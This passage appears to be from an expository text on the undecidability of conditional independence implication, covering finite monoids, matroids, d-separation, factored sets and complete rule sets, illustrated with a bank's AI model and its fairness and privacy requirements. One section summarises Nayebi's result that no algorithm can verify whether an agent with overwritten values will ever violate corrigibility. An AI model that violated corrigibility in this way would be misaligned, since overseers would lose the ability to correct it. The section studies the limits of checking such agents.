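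These maps form a monoid, which is a set with an associative multiplication and an element 1 that changes nothing. An equation between products may follow from others. For example, if xy = 1 in a finite monoid, then yx = 1. The powers of x cannot all be different, so xᵐ⁺ⁿ = xᵐ for some m and some n of at least 1. Multiplying both sides on the right by yᵐ gives xⁿ = 1. Then y = xⁿ⁻¹xy = xⁿ⁻¹, so yx = xⁿ = 1.

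In an infinite monoid, xy = 1 does not always imply yx = 1. Suppose y puts a 0 in front of an endless sequence and x deletes the first entry. Then xy, which applies y first, changes nothing, but yx replaces the first entry with 0. Restricting to finite monoids therefore changes which implications hold. Deciding whether a given set of equations implies another equation in every finite monoid is called the word problem for finite monoids, and Gurevich proved in 1966 that no algorithm solves it in all cases.

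Every finite monoid has a copy among the addition-preserving maps from some finite abelian group to itself. For example, the group can consist of bit strings with one position for each element of the monoid. An element m moves the bit at position x to position mx, and bits that land in the same position are added modulo 2. Different elements give different maps because m moves the bit at position 1, the identity, to position m.

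The premises of the independence implication are that the seven A's behave like addition, that certain variables represent maps, and that these maps satisfy the given equations. The conclusion is that the variable for one map is a function of the variable for another, which is true exactly when the two maps are equal. The implication is therefore valid exactly when the corresponding equation follows from the given ones in every finite monoid.

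The theorem concerns groups of variables that don't overlap, but a functional dependence such as Y ⊥ Y | X contains the same variable twice. *The Undecidability of Conditional Affine Information Inequalities and Conditional Independence Implication* (Li, 2021) had already shown how to replace such statements with ones that don't overlap.

### A proof through matroids and finite groups

Kühne and Yashfe (2022), in *On Entropic and Almost Multilinear Representability of Matroids*, independently reached the same result, and so also answered a question that Geiger and Pearl had asked in 1993. A matroid is a finite set in which every subset has a rank, a whole number that follows rules modelled on the dimension of a set of vectors. A matroid is entropic if there are random variables, one for each element, whose joint entropies are proportional to the ranks. In the two-coin assistant, for example,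 S, B and D each have one bit of entropy, and any two of them have two bits jointly, as do all three.

Kühne and Yashfe prove that no algorithm decides whether a given matroid is entropic. They start from a group (a monoid in which every element has an inverse) described by a list of generators and a list of equations between them. They rewrite the equations so that each sets a product of three generators equal to 1. They then draw a triangle and on each side put one point per generator. For each equation, the three corresponding points, one from each side, form an additional line.

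If the matroid of this figure is entropic, any two variables on a line determine the third. Each point on a side therefore gives a reversible map from values at one corner to values at the next. For the three points of an equation, applying their maps in turn around the triangle returns every value to where it started. This turns the generators into distinct permutations of a finite set that satisfy all the equations.

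The reverse direction is harder because, in an entropic matroid, points must also be independent wherever the figure has no line. Kühne and Yashfe therefore first "scramble" the group's description by adding generators and equations that don't change the original question. Their result then follows from Slobodskoi's 1981 theorem that no algorithm decides whether a given generator can differ from 1 in some finite group that satisfies the equations.

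An algorithm for the implication problem would decide whether these matroids are entropic, because their requirements consist of independences and functional dependences. Any point on a side forms a triple of Li's kind with the two corners, so all the variables have the same number of values. If that number can be greater than one, the matroid is entropic. Otherwise the requirements imply that every variable is constant, which the algorithm would detect.

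It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every list of independences and functional dependences, whether the list forces a particular variable to be constant. Applying this to safety specifications is an inference, but a forced constant is the consequence a designer most wants to rule out. The two requirements from the bank's auditors and privacy officers forced the decision to be constant, and a few lines of algebra were enough to show it, but no general method can find every such conflict and also clear every specification that has none.

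### What a search can confirm

A designer can always confirm that an implication fails, given enough time. Abo Khamis, Kolaitis and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Problems in Information Theory*, describe a search that finds a counterexample whenever one exists:

1. Choose a number N of values for each variable, starting with 1.
2. Treat the probability of each combination of values as an unknown. With n variables there are Nⁿ unknowns.
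3. Write each premise as equations between sums and products of these unknowns, and add the condition that the conclusion fails.
4. Use Tarski's algorithm, which decides any statement about real numbers built from addition and multiplication, to check whether a solution exists.
5. If there is a solution, stop, because the implication is false. Otherwise increase N by 1 and repeat.

Tarski's algorithm is necessary because even a single N allows infinitely many probability tables, which a computer cannot try one at a time. For the false inference from S ⊥ M₁ and S ⊥ M₂ to S ⊥ (M₁, M₂), the search stops at N = 2, where there are eight unknowns and the four rows of coin flips described earlier are a solution. Ten variables of ten values each would give ten billion unknowns, so the search works in principle but is not practical.

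If the implication is valid, the search for a counterexample never stops. A designer who has waited a year cannot tell whether the implication is valid or the search has not yet reached the smallest counterexample.

No program can list all the valid implications and only those. If one could, the designer could run it alongside the program that detects invalid implications, and one of the two would eventually settle any given case. Together they would form an algorithm for the implication problem, and Li's theorem rules out such an algorithm.

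A proof system for independence therefore cannot be complete if it proves only valid implications and a computer can check its proofs. Otherwise, a computer could list every valid implication by going through all possible texts in order of length and picking out the correct proofs. This rules out a complete infinite set of rules generated by a program, a possibility that Studený's theorem left open.

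The limit applies even to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics. For a version of the problem in which one variable must be binary, Li showed in 2021 how to construct an implication that ZFC, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute. In the general problem, a consistent ZFC proves only valid implications, because a false one would have a counterexample, and ZFC could prove that the counterexample works. By the listing argument, it therefore cannot prove all the valid ones.

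Existing software works from a much smaller set of facts. It can decide whether a conclusion follows from the rule that conditional mutual information is never negative, in time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Here is a valid implication about the bank's two logs that it would miss. Suppose the bank knows that

- S ⊥ B
- L₁ ⊥ L₂ | S
- L₁ ⊥ L₂ | B
- B ⊥ L₁ | L₂.

These facts imply L₁ ⊥ L₂. The proof that Abo Khamis and colleagues give uses a family of inequalities due to Matúš, one for each whole number k from 1 upwards:

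I(L₁;L₂) ≤ I(L₁;L₂|S) + ½(k + 3) I(L₁;L₂|B) + I(S;B) + ½(k − 1) I(B;L₁|L₂) + (1/k) I(B;L₂|L₁).

The four facts make every term on the right zero except the last. So I(L₁;L₂) is at most I(B;L₂|L₁) divided by k for every k, which means I(L₁;L₂) must be zero. Each inequality alone still allows a small positive value, and only the whole infinite family rules it out. Abo Khamis and colleagues note that no single linear inequality would be enough.

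Combining the constraints into one does not make the problem easier. A designer could require the conditional mutual informations in a specification to sum to zero, which is equivalent to requiring each to be zero because none can be negative. But Li shows that it is still undecidable whether one linear condition on entropies implies another.

### The size of the smallest counterexample

No computer can calculate, for every specification, a number N such that any false implication has a counterexample with at most N values per variable. If one could, the designer could search up to N and, on finding no counterexample, conclude that the implication is valid, which would again decide the implication problem. Li concludes that no such limit can be calculated for a related problem about sending messages through networks, and the argument carries over to independence.

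For any fixed number of variables k, there is a size N such that every false implication has a counterexample with at most N values per variable. There are only finitely many possible implications, each false one has a smallest counterexample, and N can be the largest of their sizes. But no computable function of k is an upper bound on N for every k. That excludes 2ᵏ, 2 to the power 2ᵏ, and every other formula that a program can evaluate. Finding no counterexample among all tables with up to a million values per variable therefore does not prove an implication, unless something else is known about the variables, such as a limit on how many values they can take.

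### Verifying a program is a different problem

Another undecidability result in AI safety concerns programs instead of specifications. Nayebi considers an attacker who overwrites an agent's values, leaving its overseers with an unknown program. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility.

The proof uses Alan Turing's halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever finishes. For any program P, we can build an agent that only runs P and then, if P finishes, performs one forbidden action. The agent is safe exactly when P runs forever, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem. The proof works for any choice of forbidden action.

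Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can consult the outcome of an oversight procedure, such as a debate between two AI systems. If the agents can consult the same outcomes, the checker still cannot decide every case.

Safety over a limited number of steps is decidable if each step takes a limited time and involves finitely many random choices, because a checker can go through every possible run. This may take very long, since 100 steps with one random bit each allow 2¹⁰⁰ runs. Nayebi proposes a faster test that samples runs, adds noise to protect private data, and passes the agent if the estimated frequency of violations is below one quarter.

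This test does not match Nayebi's definition of safety, which requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero. An agent that violates corrigibility in one run in a hundred would almost always pass. Sampling can support a weaker guarantee. An agent that misbehaves in one run in a thousand has only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a violation, so 3,000 clean runs are good evidence that the risk per run is below one in a thousand.

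| | Verifying an agent | Comparing specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A program and its environment | A list of independence statements |
| Question | Can the agent ever do something forbidden? | Does the conclusion hold whenever the premises do? |
| What a search can confirm | A possible violation | A counterexample |
| What no method can always confirm | That no violation is possible | That the implication is valid |
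| Source of the difficulty | The halting problem | The word problem for finite monoids |

Either problem can be easy when the other is hard. An assistant that looks up each decision in a short table is easy to verify, even if the bank wrote its requirements in a form whose consequences nobody can work out. Conversely, the consequences of the requirement D ⊥ S are easy to understand, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will always satisfy that requirement.

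Li's theorem also does not rule out checking a guarantee in a finished system. If the bank knows the joint distribution of D and S, it can test D ⊥ S with a little arithmetic, without deriving it. Derivations matter when the guarantee has to cover every system that meets the specification, including those not yet built.

### Whether the hard cases are artificial

Nobody would write a safety specification that encodes a monoid. Written out in full, Li's conditions use 11 helper variables to represent a single map and another 48 for each equation between products. A bank's specification, with six requirements on ten variables, is much smaller. Every implication that earlier sections needed had a short proof or a small counterexample, and most real specifications may be just as easy, though Li's theorem doesn't establish how common the hard cases are.

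But Li builds the hard cases from ordinary parts. Variables that are independent in pairs but dependent as a triple appeared in the bank's audit, its message filter and its logs. Auditors ask for functional dependence when decisions must be reproducible. A specification that combines many requirements of these two kinds uses the same kinds of statement as Li's proof, so a designer cannot tell from these alone that it is not one of the hard cases.

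Kühne and Yashfe's theorem also settles a question from cryptography. In secret sharing, a dealer splits a secret among several people so that certain authorised groups can recover it by combining their shares, while every other group learns nothing. The bank did this when it recorded a coin flip in one log and the exclusive-or of that flip and the decision in the other. A scheme is ideal if each share is only as large as the secret, as it is for those two logs when half of all customers get an offer. Martin asked in 1991 which lists of authorised groups allow an ideal scheme, and Kühne and Yashfe show that no algorithm can decide this for every list.

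A bank that divides sensitive records among its overseers faces this kind of question. The lists that Kühne and Yashfe's proof needs encode groups and equations, and a bank with four overseers would not produce one by accident. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect that a checker will usually work, but it does not justify drawing a conclusion when the checker returns no result.

Undecidability is a property of the infinite family of implication questions. For any particular specification, the implication is either valid or not, so a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct, although we may not know which. Li's theorem does not identify any specification of practical interest whose consequences cannot be determined. It also does not apply directly to requirements that are not conditional independence statements, such as the equal means required by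 utility indifference.

If the bank wants its other constraints to imply D ⊥ S but has found neither a proof nor a counterexample, it can add D ⊥ S to the specification as a requirement. This excludes no further systems if the other constraints already imply it. Otherwise, the longer list might force the decision to be constant. The bank can rule that out by finding one probability table that meets every requirement and in which the decision still varies.

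## Constraints taken from one causal diagram and from two

A designer can avoid the undecidable cases by writing the whole specification as one causal diagram. The diagram stands for a list of independence statements, one for each variable given its direct causes, and a quick test called d-separation finds every independence that follows from that list.

### Chains, forks and colliders

The test follows paths between two variables, moving along arrows in either direction. Whether information can pass through a variable B on a path depends on which way the path's arrows point at B.

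- In a chain, A → B → C, A affects C through B. Information passes unless we already know B.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, B is a common cause of A and C. Information passes unless we already know B.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, A and C both affect B. Information passes only if we know B or something downstream of B.

A path is blocked if at least one variable along it stops information from passing. X and Y are d-separated given Z if every path between them is blocked when Z is known.

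Suppose the customer's group S affects the customer's file X, and the assistant makes its decision D from that file. The bank's marketing emails M also depend on the file. Staff may press the off-switch B because they dislike a decision or because the computer has a fault F, and a press may lead to an incident report R. The arrows are S → X, X → D, X → M, D → B, F → B and B → R.

| Variables | Known | Path | Result |
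|---|---|---|---|
| D and S | nothing | S → X → D | Open, so no guarantee |
| D and S | X | S → X → D | Blocked at X, so D ⊥ S \| X |
| D and M | nothing | D ← X → M | Open, so no guarantee |
| D and M | X | D ← X → M | Blocked at X, so D ⊥ M \| X |
| D and F | nothing | D → B ← F | Blocked at B, so D ⊥ F |
| D and F | R | D → B ← F | Open, so no guarantee |
| S and F | X and R | S → X → D → B ← F | Blocked at X, so S ⊥ F \| (X, R) |

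Decisions and computer faults are independent overall, but not necessarily among cases with an incident report. If a case has a report and the computer had no fault, staff probably disliked the decision. An auditor who reads only incident reports may therefore find a link between faults and decisions even though neither affects the other.

Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, state the theorem that d-separation finds exactly the independences that hold in every distribution that fits the diagram. They also give an algorithm that avoids listing all the paths. It first marks every variable that is known or has a known variable downstream. It then spreads outward from X one arrow at a time, continuing past a variable only if information can pass between the two arrows that meet there. Its running time is proportional to the number of arrows.

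Meek (2013), in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, proves that for every diagram, and for any finite number of values per variable, some distribution has exactly the independences that d-separation finds. Making the variables binary therefore never creates extra consequences when the constraints come from a single diagram, although it can with a general list of statements, as it does in the conflict between parity and separation.

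However, a diagram can express much less than a general list. As Li notes, variables that are all independent of one another fit every diagram, even if each of them varies. No diagram can therefore force a decision to be constant, which removes the danger that arose with the bank's auditors and privacy officers. But no diagram can express the auditors' requirement, because every diagram allows a decision that varies independently of the file, and such a decision is not a function of the file.

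### Independence by cancellation

A system that fits a diagram may have independences that the diagram does not imply. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) gives an example from Hesslow. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. Suppose a pill directly adds 2 cases per 10,000 women and lowers the chance of pregnancy by 20 percentage points, and pregnancy adds 10 cases per 10,000 (the numbers are invented). The two effects cancel, so thrombosis is equally common with and without the pill. Among women who are not pregnant, however, those on the pill have the higher risk. Someone inferring the diagram from these independences alone could conclude that the pill and thrombosis both affect pregnancy but not each other.

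The bank's fair rule X + 40S ≥ 600 also relies on cancellation. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that in a linear model, each open path contributes the product of the effects along it. The path through the credit score contributes −40 points and the direct path contributes +40, so they cancel. If the rest of the score is independent of S, then D ⊥ S. But d-separation does not imply this independence, because the diagram contains both S → X → D and S → D. If S lowered scores by 41 points instead of 40 next year, the independence would disappear while the diagram stayed the same.

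Effects can also cancel across the values of an unrecorded variable, a pattern that *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) studies. Under the morning rule, effects cancel this way along a single arrow from S to D, because group 1 gains as many offers in the morning as it loses in the afternoon.

Meek proves that distributions with such extra independences, like the invariant models of Fawkes and Evans, have measure zero. But here too, engineers can produce them on purpose. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, points out that control systems such as thermostats are built to cancel outside influences. In one simulation, the controller's output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance it was counteracting. The disturbance and the output were linked only through the controlled quantity, yet that quantity's correlations with them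 were 0.043 and 0.002 respectively, too small to distinguish from zero. This pattern persists when the parameters change. Software that adjusted the bank's thresholds every week to keep offer rates equal could similarly hide a lasting effect of group on decisions.

A designer who needs an independence that the diagram does not imply has to add it as a separate requirement. Any single statement X ⊥ Y | Z can be written as a second diagram with an arrow between every pair of variables except X and Y, so the variables must then fit both diagrams.

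### What two diagrams imply together

Li gives a small example with four variables. Suppose W is the customer's group, X the customer's file, Y a summary that the assistant writes, and Z an outside lender's decision. The bank's engineers draw the chain W → X → Y → Z, because the assistant writes the summary from the file and the lender sees only the summary. The privacy team requires the summary to reveal nothing about the group or the file, written (W, X) ⊥ Y. It places no constraint on the lender's decision, so its diagram has the arrow W → X and arrows from W, X and Y into Z.

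1. (W, X) ⊥ Z | Y (the engineers' diagram)
2. (W, X) ⊥ Y (the privacy team's diagram)
3. (W, X) ⊥ (Y, Z) (contraction, from lines 1 and 2)

The lender's decision is therefore unrelated to the customer. Neither diagram alone implies this. If all four variables are copies of one coin flip, they fit the engineers' diagram but violate line 3. If W, X and Y are separate coin flips and Z is a copy of W, they fit the privacy team's diagram but violate line 3. Each team could run d-separation on its own diagram without finding the problem.

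In this case, the two diagrams together are equivalent to a single one with only the arrows W → X and Y → Z, so d-separation determines which other independences follow. Other pairs are not equivalent to any single diagram. For those, researchers had tried listing the independences of both diagrams and applying the semi-graphoid rules, but this can miss consequences. Li's 2024 theorem shows that no algorithm can take two diagrams and a statement about three single variables, such as X ⊥ Y | Z, and always decide correctly whether the diagrams together imply it.

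This goes beyond Li's general theorem, which allows any number of statements and might therefore need any number of diagrams. It also means that no program can convert every pair of diagrams into a form that a second program could use to answer all such questions. But the problem is easy if the bank knows only that at least one of the diagrams is right, because an independence is then guaranteed exactly when d-separation finds it in both.

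### How the proof gets down to two diagrams

Li starts from an undecidable version of the implication problem in which every variable is uniform over the same number of values, ℓ, and is a function of three independent variables. The premises include functional dependences and any number of independences between pairs of variables, so two diagrams would not be enough if each pair needed its own.

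Li uses a counting argument to replace each of these independences with a few functional dependences. The three independent variables have ℓ³ equally likely combinations of values. Two variables V and V′ are independent exactly when one can add a third variable, with ℓ values, so that V, V′ and the added variable determine the original three and are determined by them. V, V′ and the added variable have at most ℓ³ combinations, so all of these must occur equally often, which makes V and V′ independent. After a further step that removes the assumption of uniformity, only two groups of mutually independent variables and a list of functional dependences remain. Each diagram can make the variables in one group independent by having no arrows into them.

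The functional dependences are harder, because a diagram cannot impose them directly. To impose them indirectly, Li puts some variables in opposite orders in the two diagrams. One has a path from U through Y to Z, and the other has U → Z → Y. Together they imply U ⊥ Z | Y and U ⊥ Y | Z, the premises of the intersection rule. As with the matching district and branch codes, all the information that Y and Z carry about U must lie in a part T that either variable determines by itself.

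Suppose T₁ is the part of this kind in Y₁, T₂ is the one in Y₂, and T₂ should be a function of T₁. The diagrams contain further variables that carry the same parts, which we call copies of Y₁ and Y₂. In one diagram, a copy of Y₂ has a copy of Y₁ as its only neighbour, so the copy of Y₂ is independent of Y₂ given the copy of Y₁. But T₂ can be computed from either Y₂ or its copy, so T₂ must be independent of itself given the copy of Y₁, which is only possible if that copy determines T₂. Li shows that T₁ alone then determines T₂. Two diagrams can impose the whole list of functional dependences if each dependence has its own set of copies.

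This construction, together with the proofs it builds on, turns a computer program into a pair of diagrams and an independence statement. Some programs run forever even though the ZFC axioms cannot prove that they do. Li concludes that one can construct a pair of diagrams, though enormous ones, and an independence statement such that, if ZFC is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute that the diagrams imply the statement.

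### When a specification amounts to two diagrams

Li's paper is about combining the knowledge of several agents, each with its own diagram. Applying it to safety specifications is an inference, and it requires both diagrams to constrain the same variables in the same system. Two teams' requirements for one assistant meet this condition if the assistant must satisfy both, but diagrams of the assistant before and after an update do not, because they describe different distributions.

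Many pairs that meet this condition are still easy. If one diagram contains only some of the arrows of the other, any distribution that fits it also fits the other, so the diagram with more arrows adds nothing. A pair is also easy if teams agree on the order in which things happen, so that every arrow in both diagrams points from an earlier variable to a later one, and every combination of values has positive probability. The two diagrams together are then equivalent to the single diagram that keeps only the arrows they share. For any variable V, each diagram makes V independent of all other earlier variables given its direct causes in that diagram. The semi-graphoid rules and intersection then make V independent of all other earlier variables given only the direct causes that the diagrams share.

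In the lender example, the shared arrows are W → X and Y → Z, which is the right answer. The shortcut does not apply to Li's undecidable pairs, because their diagrams put the same variables in opposite orders. Two accurate causal diagrams of one system should agree on the order, so the shortcut covers many practical cases.

Keeping only the arrows that two diagrams share can fail when one variable is a function of another. Suppose district and branch codes always match, and D is an assistant's decision. One team draws district → branch and district → D, while another draws district → branch → D. Both diagrams fit an assistant that decides by district. They share only the arrow district → branch, so the resulting diagram would wrongly imply that the decision is independent of both codes.

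Two teams' diagrams can never contradict each other, but together they may be useless, as they were for the lender. Li leaves open whether an algorithm can tell if a set of diagrams forces all the variables to be independent.

A path-specific objective also involves two diagrams, but not a pair of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues delete the arrows through which the agent's action influences the delicate state, directly or through the rest of the environment, but only in the model that scores the agent's actions. The variables in the real environment therefore need not fit the edited diagram.

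Even if a designer required the real variables to fit both diagrams, Li's theorem would not be an obstacle. The edited diagram has only some of the original's arrows, so running d-separation on the edited one would be enough.

### Factored space models

d-separation on a single diagram can also miss independences that arise when one variable is a function of others. Suppose the assistant computes a risk score from the file and then makes a decision D at random, with probabilities that depend on the score. The diagram is file → score → D. The file determines the score, so D is independent of the score given the file. d-separation misses this because an arrow runs from the score to D.

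An extension called D-separation, with a capital D, also treats a variable as known if the known variables determine it. Under the definition in *Bayes-Ball* (2013), D-separation covers a case of this form, because the file determines the score and this blocks the path, although *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) states that even D-separation does not. Its limitation, as Mayer (2024) explains in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, is that it ignores which function computes a variable, so it misses independences that depend on a particular function, such as exclusive-or.

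Garrabrant and colleagues start from independent sources of randomness, called factors, rather than from a diagram. Every variable is a function of the factors. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

Conditioning needs more care. Let the factors be two coins, and suppose we learn that they landed the same way. The first coin now reveals the second, so its history should include both. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define the history of X given an event as the smallest set of factors that meets two conditions:

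- Within the event, these factors determine X.
- One can check whether the event occurred by checking these factors and the remaining factors separately.

The event that the two coins match cannot be expressed as one condition on the first coin and another on the second, so given that event, the history of either coin contains both coins. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories given that value have no factor in common.

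The main theorem is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if X ⊥ Y | Z holds in every distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that it is enough for X ⊥ Y | Z to hold for all such distributions in some small neighbourhood. This is because the independence is a polynomial equation in the factors' probabilities, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a neighbourhood is zero everywhere. An independence that arises by cancellation is not structural, so some small change to the factors' probabilities will break it.

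The theorem for d-separation is a special case of this one. To convert a diagram, one creates a factor for each variable and each combination of values of its direct causes. The diagram S → D, with both variables binary, has three factors: one for S, one for the decision D if S = 0, and one for D if S = 1. For the variables in the diagram, structural independence gives the same answers as d-separation.

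These factors are unsuitable for judging counterfactual fairness because they imply that the decisions a customer would receive in the two groups are independent draws. With a 30% refusal rate in each group, the two decisions would then agree for 58% of customers, but the observed frequencies are consistent with any agreement rate from 40% to 100%.

### The exclusive-or messages

The messages that got past the bank's filter are a good test. Their factors are the customer's group S and the assistant's private coin K. Suppose an outside lender combines the two messages into V = M₁ XOR M₂, which equals S.

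| Variable | Formula | History |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ | K | K |
| M₂ | K XOR S | S and K |
| V | M₁ XOR M₂ | S |

M₁ is structurally independent of S, but M₂ is not, because its history contains S. M₂ still passed the filter, because with a fair coin the effects of the two outcomes cancel and M₂ is statistically independent of S. If K came up 1 in 51% of cases, M₂ would equal 1 for 51% of group 0 and 49% of group 1, and with groups of equal size it would carry about 0.0003 bits of information about S.

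V and K are structurally independent because V is the exclusive-or of M₁ and M₂, which cancels K and leaves only S. The diagram tests, d-separation and D-separation, both miss this independence because a path leads from K through M₁ to V. Most other functions of M₁ and M₂ would depend on K.

| Rule | Independence in a distribution | d-separation | Structural independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-graphoid rules | Hold | Hold | Hold |
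| Composition | Can fail | Holds | Holds |
| Intersection | Can fail | Holds | Can fail |

Composition holds for structural independence because the history of a pair of variables is the union of their histories. If no message has S in its history, no combination of messages can reveal S, so a filter that checked histories would need to check each message only once. Intersection correctly fails for the matching district and branch codes.

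The filter would need access to the assistant's program, because the messages alone don't determine their histories. It would also reject some harmless messages, such as M₂ when K is a secret key that the lender never learns. M₂ is then a perfectly encrypted record of the customer's group, which the bank may have good reason to send. A designer has to choose between a strict rule that is easy to combine across messages and a statistical rule that permits encryption but requires checking the messages jointly.

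Garrabrant developed finite factored sets, an earlier version of the theory, partly to model agents. In the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he explains that an agent chooses an action by predicting its consequences. The prediction is a simplified copy of the future, so drawing an arrow from the future to the prediction would create a loop. Garrabrant's framework orders variables by their histories instead of by arrows. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's, so a simplified copy never comes later than the detailed version.

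In the example, M₁ comes before M₂. An observer could infer this order if K were slightly biased, because M₁ would then be independent of M₁ XOR M₂ while M₂ would not. When K is a fair coin, both messages are independent of M₁ XOR M₂, and the observer cannot tell from the data which came first.

Mayer extends the equivalence theorem to variables with infinitely many values. The theorem does not help with Li's problem because it assumes one known list of factors and known functions of those factors. Two diagrams generally give two different lists of factors, and nothing shows how the lists are related.

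## Restricted constraints and variables of bounded size

Fast methods for reasoning about a specification exist if it fits a single causal diagram, if none of its independence statements has a condition, or if each of them mentions every variable. If every variable has a limited number of values, an algorithm can decide any implication in principle, though the computation is usually too large to carry out.

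### Statements without conditions

Secrecy requirements often have no condition. The bank's messages should reveal nothing about the customer's group, S ⊥ (M₁, M₂), and its two logs should be independent, L₁ ⊥ L₂. Demographic parity, D ⊥ S, has the same form. Dan Geiger, Azaria Paz and Judea Pearl found four rules that derive every valid implication between such statements:

- Trivial independence: every group of variables is independent of the empty group.
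- Symmetry: X ⊥ Y implies Y ⊥ X.
- Decomposition: X ⊥ (Y, Z) implies X ⊥ Y.
- Exchange: X ⊥ Y and (X, Y) ⊥ Z together imply X ⊥ (Y, Z).

Kontinen, Link and Väänänen prove in *Independence in Database Relations* that these rules are also complete for the database relation described earlier. The two relations therefore have the same implications when there are no conditions, although they differ in general.

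The completeness proof also gives an algorithm for deciding whether a set of premises implies X ⊥ Y. The algorithm first deletes from the premises every variable that is in neither X nor Y. It then looks for a premise that mentions all the remaining variables and has at least one on each side. Such a premise splits the variables into two independent parts, and X ⊥ Y holds exactly when it holds within each part, so the algorithm can check each part separately.

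If there is no such premise and X and Y are not empty, the implication is false. As a counterexample, let the variables in X and Y be fair bits that always contain an even number of 1s but are otherwise random. The bits in any smaller selection are independent, so every premise holds, but X and Y are dependent.

Suppose the bank requires S ⊥ M₁ and (S, M₁) ⊥ M₂, and wants to know whether S ⊥ (M₁, M₂) follows. The second requirement involves all three variables and splits them into {S, M₁} and {M₂}. Within {S, M₁} we need S ⊥ M₁, which is the first requirement, and within {M₂} there is nothing to check, so the implication holds. If the bank instead required only that each pair of variables be independent, no requirement would involve all three, and the exclusive-or messages that got past its filter would be a counterexample.

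This method takes polynomial time, so it can handle long specifications. But avoiding conditions can make a requirement too strict. For example, requiring (S, M₁) ⊥ M₂ forbids the assistant to send the same message twice, even though the repeat would reveal nothing new. To permit repetition, the bank would have to require S ⊥ M₂ | M₁, which has a condition.

### Statements that mention every variable

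A statement X ⊥ Y | Z is saturated if X, Y and Z together contain every variable in the specification. The rule that a decision may depend only on approved inputs has this form, because it makes the decision independent of all other variables given those inputs. Geiger and Pearl, and also Malvestuto, gave a complete set of rules for deriving saturated statements from one another. It consists of trivial independence, symmetry, weak union and a rule called weak contraction:

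(X, Y) ⊥ W | Z and X ⊥ Y | (Z, W) together imply X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z.

Decomposition is missing because it drops a variable, which would leave a statement that is no longer saturated.

Suppose a specification has four variables: the customer's group S, the file F, the decision D and a message M.

1. (D, M) ⊥ S | F (the group affects the decision and message only through the file)
2. D ⊥ M | (F, S) (given the file and group, the message says nothing about the decision)
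3. D ⊥ (M, S) | F (weak contraction, from lines 1 and 2)

The decision therefore depends only on the file. As Kontinen and colleagues note, a computer can decide such implications in almost linear time, so doubling the length of the specification only slightly more than doubles the running time.

For saturated premises, the list test of Niepert and colleagues described earlier is also exact. If some set of variables is on the conclusion's list but on none of the premises' lists, making the variables in that set constant and all the others copies of one coin flip gives a counterexample. Niepert and colleagues prove that if the premises are saturated and no such set exists, the implication holds, even if the conclusion leaves out some variables.

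In the example, D ⊥ S does not follow, because its list contains the empty set and both premises have conditions. If all four variables are copies of one coin flip, the premises hold but D and S are dependent. The same counterexample works for any specification in which every statement has a condition, so rules about approved inputs cannot guarantee demographic parity on their own.

Many specifications mix the two forms. The bank's audit requirements, Q ⊥ O and D ⊥ Q | O, combine an unconditional statement with a saturated one. The rules for either form alone do not cover such a mixture, although this one had a short proof.

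### Single statements and other mixtures

Guo and colleagues give an exact test for what follows from a specification that consists of a single statement, which may say that several groups of variables are mutually independent. If no variable appears twice in the specification or in the conclusion, the conclusion follows exactly when it conditions on every variable the specification conditions on, conditions on no variable from outside the specification, and places variables in different groups only if the specification does too. Suppose the bank requires the decision D, the message M and a log L to be mutually independent given the file F. Then D ⊥ M | (F, L) follows, but D ⊥ M does not, because it does not condition on F.

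Specifications can also combine independence constraints with other kinds of requirement. For example, the bank may want the assistant's offer rate to stay the same after an update, which requires two variables to have the same distribution. *Implication Problems over Positive Semirings* (Hirvonen, 2026) collects old and new results on such combinations. In the table, "matching distributions" means that two single variables have the same probabilities, either value by value or after relabelling the values.

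| Requirements on random variables | Finite complete set of rules | Cost of deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Functional dependence and saturated independence | Yes | Polynomial |
| Unconditional independence and matching distributions | Yes | Polynomial |
| Functional dependence and matching distributions | No | Polynomial |
| Functional dependence and unconditional independence | No | Undecidable |

The third row shows that a problem can be easy even if no finite set of rules is complete. Suppose V₁ determines V₂, V₂ has the same distribution as V₃, V₃ determines V₄, and V₄ has the same distribution as V₁. A variable never has more entropy than one that determines it, so entropy cannot rise at any step of this cycle. Since it returns to its starting value, all four entropies are equal. Then H(V₁|V₂) = H(V₁) − H(V₂) = 0, so V₂ also determines V₁. Longer cycles need longer rules, but a computer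 can quickly find a cycle of any length.

The last row is the worrying one for a designer because it combines the requirements of the bank's auditors with those of its privacy officers. Each kind is easy to reason about alone, but no algorithm can handle every combination.

### Turning an implication into polynomial equations

A limit on the number of values of every variable makes all these combinations decidable. Niepert, in *Logical Inference Algorithms and Matrix Representations for Probabilistic Conditional Independence*, proves this with equations like those in the search for counterexamples described earlier. Since the sizes are fixed, one round of that search is enough. Take the earlier result that parity and separation together force the outcome Y to be independent of the group S or of the decision D, if all three are binary. Let p(d, s, y) stand for the eight unknown probabilities,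 and let a plus sign in place of a letter mean the sum over both its values. A counterexample would be eight numbers such that:

- none is negative and they add up to 1
- p(0, 0, +) p(1, 1, +) = p(0, 1, +) p(1, 0, +), which is parity
- p(0, 0, y) p(1, 1, y) = p(0, 1, y) p(1, 0, y) for y = 0 and y = 1, which is separation
- p(+, 0, 0) p(+, 1, 1) ≠ p(+, 0, 1) p(+, 1, 0), so that S and Y are dependent
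- p(0, +, 0) p(1, +, 1) ≠ p(0, +, 1) p(1, +, 0), so that D and Y are dependent.

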